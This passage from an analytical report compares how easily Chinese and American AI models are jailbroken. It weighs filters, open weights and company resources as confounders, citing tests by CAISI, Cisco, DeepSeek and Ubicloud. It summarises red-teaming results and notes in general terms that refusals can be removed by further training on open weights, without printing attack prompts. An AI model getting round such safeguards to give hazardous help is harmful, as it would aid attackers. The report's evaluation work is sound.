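None of this obliges a company to pass a test. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview republished by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the Framework is guidance and not compulsory, although regulators can measure companies against it. SemiAnalysis likewise found no mandatory duties in it that depend on what a model can do. For political refusals, a company must report a percentage, and this difference is what one would expect if hazard safeguards were being neglected.

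The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, also tests AI models. In July 2025 it examined 15: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu, now Z.ai. The tests covered the safety of models that write code, according to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding.

| CAICT's rating | Models |
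|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT found serious weaknesses in Chinese models and reported them, but ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results. Customers could not tell which two models were high risk, and the developers of those models had little to fear from the finding. In another test, CAICT reported that a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack, which means it tripled. Without the starting rate, readers cannot tell whether it rose from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%.

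CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains to its tests in a February 2026 update, according to AI Safety in China. For its 2026 round, it invited companies to register for testing and promised certificates and published results, so a company that expects to do badly can presumably stay away. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes does not make up for this. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test advanced models independently.

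### If China made hazard tests compulsory

China has begun to draft a compulsory national standard for AI agent safety, and it could show which explanation is better. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said the standard would be the first in the world. It also reports that three Chinese agencies issued a policy in May 2026 that names loss of control as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent.

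Once the standard takes effect, testers could run the same hijacking tests and political questions on each company's models from before and after. If neglect is the explanation, hijacking should become harder while political adherence stays the same. If political adherence falls, or companies meet the new standard by neglecting defenses against jailbreaks, that would be the first good evidence of crowding out. The result might also depend on money, since a company that can hire more people for the new work does not have to take them from the old. Because the standard covers agents, better resistance to hijacking would not mean that the models had become better at refusing requests for help with a weapon.

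## Other explanations: open weights, missing filters and choice of comparison

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American models that testers usually compare them with are closed and have filters around them. The companies also differ in wealth and in the customers they serve. Any of these differences could make Chinese hazard safeguards look weak even if political control did not weaken them. Statisticians call such a difference a confounder, because it varies along with the factor under study and people can easily mistake its effects for the effects of that factor. A confounder can explain the whole contrast only if it weakens hazard refusals, or makes them look weak, while leaving political adherence intact.

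### Safeguards that anyone can remove

A company that hosts a closed model can respond to an attack after release by retraining the model, adding a filter or closing the attacker's account, as OpenAI did to the China Media Project's researchers. Once a company has published its weights, it can do none of this for the copies people have already downloaded. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI warns that determined attackers could train the released model further to get around its refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor withdraw access. *DeepSeek-R1* contains a similar warning about further training.

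People can also alter open weights to make a model safer. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version of R1 called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats and resists jailbreaks better. Huawei is assessing its own product, however, and the new version doesn't protect people who keep using DeepSeek's original.

The ease of removing safeguards greatly affects the risk of misuse, but it can't explain the gap that testers measured. CAISI used a prompt, without altering the model, to get R1-0528 to answer 94% of malicious requests. In its 2026 work on GLM-5.2, CAISI states that it did not test any model whose trained refusals had been removed. Removal also doesn't explain the political refusals, since anyone who can remove refusals of hazardous requests can remove political ones too.

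### Two American open-weight models

Open release might still weaken refusals indirectly. A developer that expects some users to strip out the refusals has less reason to spend months making them withstand jailbreaks. It also can't see how people use downloaded copies, so it learns less about which attacks work. If open release explained the gap, American open-weight models should be about as easy to jailbreak as Chinese ones.

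Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fits that prediction. In January 2025, Cisco's attack worked on 96% of the requests tested on Llama and 100% of those tested on R1. OpenAI's gpt-oss does not fit the prediction. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, gpt-oss answered at most 12% of the jailbroken requests, if Ticong's range for American models includes it.

The result for gpt-oss suggests that a developer can publish a model's weights and still train it to resist a common jailbreak. Llama's result shows that a company that doesn't have to satisfy Chinese censors can release a large model about as easy to jailbreak as R1. A model can therefore be weak at refusing hazardous requests without political control, although such control could have contributed to DeepSeek's weak refusals.

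However, the two American models faced different attacks. Cisco's program searched for a separate jailbreak for each request, while CAISI used a common technique, so gpt-oss might have done much worse in Cisco's test. Meta also released Llama 3.1 about a year before OpenAI released gpt-oss, which gave OpenAI time to learn from other people's attacks. OpenAI could also draw on the safety training of its existing closed models.

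### What a test without filters measures

Missing filters could in principle explain the whole contrast between political and hazardous-request refusals. Suppose a company trains its model to follow the official line on Taiwan but relies mainly on a separate filter to block requests for malware. A tester who downloads the weights doesn't get the filter, so they will find a model that keeps to the official line but often fails to refuse malware requests. Someone using the company's own service would find strict limits on both.

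In its 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the Chinese models without filters and the American models with theirs. The American filters included classifiers for particular dangerous subjects where the developer had set up such classifiers.

This comparison shows what risk a company takes on if it hosts a Chinese model itself instead of buying access to an American one. It is also a sensible way to study misuse, since an attacker can choose the version with the fewest safeguards. But it doesn't show how Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services would respond to the same requests. It also doesn't show whether American developers trained their models to refuse more firmly, because filters may account for much of the difference.

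CAISI could have measured how much of the American lead came from filters rather than training. It ran versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with their filters switched off to measure their capabilities. It could have also given those versions its malicious cyber requests and biology questions, then compared the results with those from the filtered versions.

Anthropic's figures suggest that filters could account for much of the difference in attack success rates. According to Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Anthropic reported that its filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Without them, Anthropic's model did about as badly as R1's weights did in DeepSeek's tests. The two companies used different requests and attacks, so the close match is a coincidence. Still, a low attack success rate for a hosted American model is poor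 evidence of how well its developer trained it.

Other results show that models can refuse harmful requests without a filter. If CAISI ran gpt-oss from local weights, as it did DeepSeek's models, gpt-oss seems to have resisted the 2025 jailbreak without one. GLM-5.2 also refused most malicious cyber requests with no filter. Missing filters therefore can't fully explain R1-0528's 94% compliance rate, since DeepSeek could have trained the model to refuse more reliably.

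### DeepSeek's tests with and without its filter

In *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek also tested other companies' models on its safety questions. It treated those companies' results as including any filters they used. For its own models, it reported results both with and without its "risk control system".

| Share of answers graded unsafe | Plain questions | Questions with a jailbreak |
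|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3, weights alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0% | 12.1% |

DeepSeek appears far behind when R1's weights are compared with the American services, but ahead under attack when its own filtered service is compared with them. That lead came partly from the filter rejecting many questions. The filtered service rejected 27% of the plain questions, while Claude rejected under 4% and usually gave a safe answer instead, though OpenAI's o1 rejected about half.

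The filter made the most difference on illegal and criminal behaviour, the category that includes cybercrime, terrorism and drugs. DeepSeek wrote 440 questions for this category, 40 on each of 11 topics. R1 gave unsafe answers to about 127 of them without the filter and about 29 with it. DeepSeek's commentary says that R1 performed exceptionally well on this category, but that can only describe the filtered service, because R1 without the filter had the highest unsafe rate of any model in the comparison.

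*DeepSeek-R1* also rates the safety of the model alone as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. On plain questions, the two models' rates of unsafe answers were only about three percentage points apart, but under a jailbreak R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. A developer who relied on the "moderate" rating could therefore badly underestimate the risk of running R1 without a filter.

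The difference between R1 and V3 is harder to blame on the country, the company or the lack of a filter. DeepSeek built both models from the same base model, under the same political rules, yet without a filter the jailbreaks produced unsafe answers from R1 more than twice as often as from V3. V3's rate was only six percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, and describes R1 as lacking extensive safety training. These results suggest that the difference comes from how DeepSeek trained R1, but they don't explain why the company did not train it more thoroughly.

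V3's 36% may make it look safer than it is. DeepSeek attached jailbreaks at random from a collection of 2,232, so its figures measure an average attack, while a determined attacker would look for the most effective one. Later DeepSeek models, including V3.1, answered nearly every request in CAISI's test.

DeepSeek also reported results on HarmBench, the public test set that Cisco had used. R1's weights scored 35 out of 100 for safety, compared with 73 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek attributed much of the gap to copyright, for example requests for song lyrics, but copyright is only one of the set's seven categories and is unlikely to account for a score that low. The score rose to 58 when DeepSeek hid R1's written-out reasoning, so much of what the graders had marked as unsafe was apparently in the reasoning and not in the final answer.

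### Whether DeepSeek's filter works outside DeepSeek's tests

The China Media Project doubts that the filter solved the problem. Its newsletter, Lingua Sinica, calls the results of the group's tests on DeepSeek's website "hardly encouraging". The researchers jailbroke the models they tried in about five minutes. The newsletter contrasts this with up to seven hours for some of the unnamed models that the British AI Security Institute tested. The comparison is loose because the institute's testers may have been attempting something harder.

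Some attacks could work very reliably even though DeepSeek's average rate of unsafe answers is 4.3%. If DeepSeek applied jailbreaks to all 1,120 of its questions, that rate would mean about 48 unsafe answers, and an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works. The filter can also miss harmful conversations that contain none of its keywords, because the second model reviews a conversation only after a keyword has flagged it.

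FAR.AI's 2026 test is stronger evidence that missing filters are not the full explanation, because nearly all its attacks on V4 Pro worked through DeepSeek's own API. CAISI's decision to run the weights without added filters therefore can't be the only reason DeepSeek's models look weak.

A filter could still explain part of the political contrast. DeepSeek's filter covers both political and hazardous content, so tests of the weights alone underestimate both kinds of refusal. They would exaggerate the contrast only if DeepSeek relied on the filter more for hazards than for politics. DeepSeek's published figures don't show whether it did, because they include no separate result for threats to national security, one of the topics in its illegal category.

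### Age, money and outside pressure

A young or poor company may not have enough people to attack its own model repeatedly and retrain it each time. It would still have to finish the political work before it could register a chatbot, so its political refusals could be stronger than its hazard refusals. This resembles crowding out, but a company with too few staff would have weak hazard safeguards even if China had no political rules.

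CAISI reports that Z.ai, which Tsinghua University researchers founded in 2019, doubled its revenue every year after 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025. It also reports that the company's market value grew from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to $65 billion by mid-July. Z.ai therefore had modest sales but could probably raise money for safety work if it chose to.

A company's age and wealth don't predict its models' test results well. Anthropic is two years younger than Z.ai, yet its models usually do best. Meta and Alibaba are much richer than Z.ai, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed nearly every request in Cisco's test, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was almost as vulnerable in long conversations in another Cisco test. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks fairly well. The number of people working on safeguards at each company would be a better measure than total revenue,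 but these comparisons don't include it.

The evidence for release speed is more direct. DeepSeek released R1 about a month after V3, and a rushed launch would explain the lack of extensive safety training. But DeepSeek released R1-0528 four months later, and CAISI still found it very easy to jailbreak. Extra time evidently doesn't help much unless the company spends it testing attacks on the model and retraining it. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks to do this kind of work, but no outside test has yet compared the model's resistance to jailbreaks before and after.

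American companies may also face more pressure from courts and customers. A company that hosts its own model has contracts with business customers, who can demand security tests or leave, but one that gives its weights away may have no contract with the people running them and earn nothing from their use. Lingua Sinica argues that the Chinese state pushes companies toward open release as part of its AI strategy, even though Chinese companies and industry associations have long known about the risk of misuse.

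This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Meta is also subject to American courts, as is Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok 4.1 Fast did very badly in one of Cisco's tests. To isolate the effect of customers, researchers would have to compare companies from the same country that sell to different kinds of buyers. They could also run the same attacks on models Z.ai released before and after its stock-market listing in January 2026.

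### The Western models chosen for comparison

Testers have usually compared Chinese models with the most resistant American ones. Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) compared R1 only with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3 Opus, all closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI also chose its American comparison models from these two companies in 2025 and 2026.

In Cisco's January 2025 results, the gap between R1 and Western models depends heavily on which Western models are chosen. Cisco's attack succeeded 100% of the time against R1 and an average of 31% of the time against o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gap of 69 points. The average for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B was 91%, a gap of nine points. The choice of comparison should matter much less for the political results, because hardly any Western developer has a reason to train its model on Chinese Communist Party positions.

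Two later Cisco studies covered more companies. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models and found weaknesses in all of them. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* lists the models, of which four were American, three Chinese and one French. The follow-up study tested closed models. Both studies measured how often attacks succeeded when the attacker could continue the conversation.

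| Model | Developer | Weights | Attacks that succeeded in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral (France) | Open | 92.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | xAI (US) | Closed | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba (China) | Open | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | Closed | 73.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google (US) | Open | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 24.7% |

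The open-weight rates come from Computer Weekly and from Hackread's *Cisco Report Warns of Major Security Gaps in Open-Weight AI Models*, and the closed-model rates come from SiliconANGLE (2026). Cisco ran the two studies months apart, so small differences between open and closed models in the table mean little. The large differences don't correspond to the developers' countries. Mistral's and xAI's models did slightly worse than Alibaba's, and Google had both one of the more vulnerable models and the least vulnerable open one.

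Gemma's good result may not carry over to larger models. It has only about a billion parameters, and long attacks could fail on a model that small simply because it loses track of the conversation. It also contains less information that could be dangerous. Grok's result depends on the setting, but it did badly by American standards on both measures. Single-message attacks on it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-5.4.

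### An American open model beside DeepSeek and Kimi

Ubicloud's study is more useful for separating DeepSeek from Chinese models in general, because it includes Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from the American chip company Nvidia. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the work from Superagent, which first ran public benchmarks on refusals, jailbreaks, planted instructions, data protection and factual accuracy. Superagent then had an AI agent devise new attacks for each model and revise any that failed.

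| Model | Public benchmarks, out of 100 | Jailbreak attempts that worked | All new attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0 | 1 of 12 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 5 of 12 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.6 | 2 of 12 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9 | 9 of 12 | 40 of 63 |

Kimi and Nemotron did about equally well on the benchmarks, and the new attacks worked on each of them more than 40% of the time. Their gap with Claude looks more like a gap between open-weight models and a closed one than a gap between China and the United States. It would have looked like a national difference if Ubicloud had compared Kimi only with Claude.

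DeepSeek's model was also weaker than Nemotron: nine of 12 jailbreaks worked on it, compared with two of 12 on Nemotron. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 80 tests. They weren't fully independent, because the agent chose different attacks for each model and built on what it had learned. But DeepSeek also did worst on the fixed public benchmarks, so the choice of attacks is unlikely to explain its poor result. Five jailbreaks worked on Kimi, which is too close to Nemotron's two to rank one above the other.

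Ubicloud attributes most of Claude's lead to the filters around it, though it calls this an interpretation rather than a result. Its study doesn't fully fit that explanation, because Superagent reached DeepSeek and Kimi through their developers' own services, not as bare weights. The scoring gave those services no credit for blocking a prompt before the model saw it. On the public benchmarks, Moonshot's service blocked only three prompts, which suggests its filter did little there. Ubicloud recommends adding a guardrail layer, a product that security companies sell, so its conclusion also deserves some scepticism on commercial grounds.

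Superagent counted an attack as successful if dangerous material appeared anywhere in the model's reasoning, even when the final answer was a refusal. This standard is reasonable for a company that shows or stores the reasoning, but it puts models that expose their full reasoning at a disadvantage against models that hide theirs. The 23-point change in R1's HarmBench score shows that the disadvantage can be large.

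### How far existing tests control for each factor

The table shows how each confounder affects the apparent gap in hazard safeguards between Chinese and American models. Of the tests listed, only CAISI's 2025 evaluation also measured adherence to official Chinese positions. The others can show that a hazard gap is smaller than it looked, but not whether the same model's political refusals are firmer.

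| Confounder | Effect on the apparent gap | Does an existing test control for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of safeguards from open weights | None in prompt-based tests, but real misuse risk is higher than they show | Yes. CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place |
| Weaker incentives to protect open-weight models | Widens it when the American models are closed | Partly. CAISI included gpt-oss in 2025, Cisco compared eight open models, and Ubicloud included Nemotron |
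| Missing filters | Widens it when only the American models have filters | Partly. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without its filter, and FAR.AI attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's API |
| Company age, staff and money | Probably widens it for small companies | No. Comparing R1 with V3 holds the company constant but does not measure its resources |
| Release speed | Probably widens it for rushed models | No |
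| Liability and customer pressure | Probably widens it | No |
| Use of the most resistant American models as the standard | Widens it | Partly. Cisco's studies include Meta, Mistral, Google and xAI, and Ubicloud's includes Nvidia |
| Grading of visible reasoning | Widens it when American models hide theirs | Partly. DeepSeek scored R1 on HarmBench with its reasoning shown and hidden |
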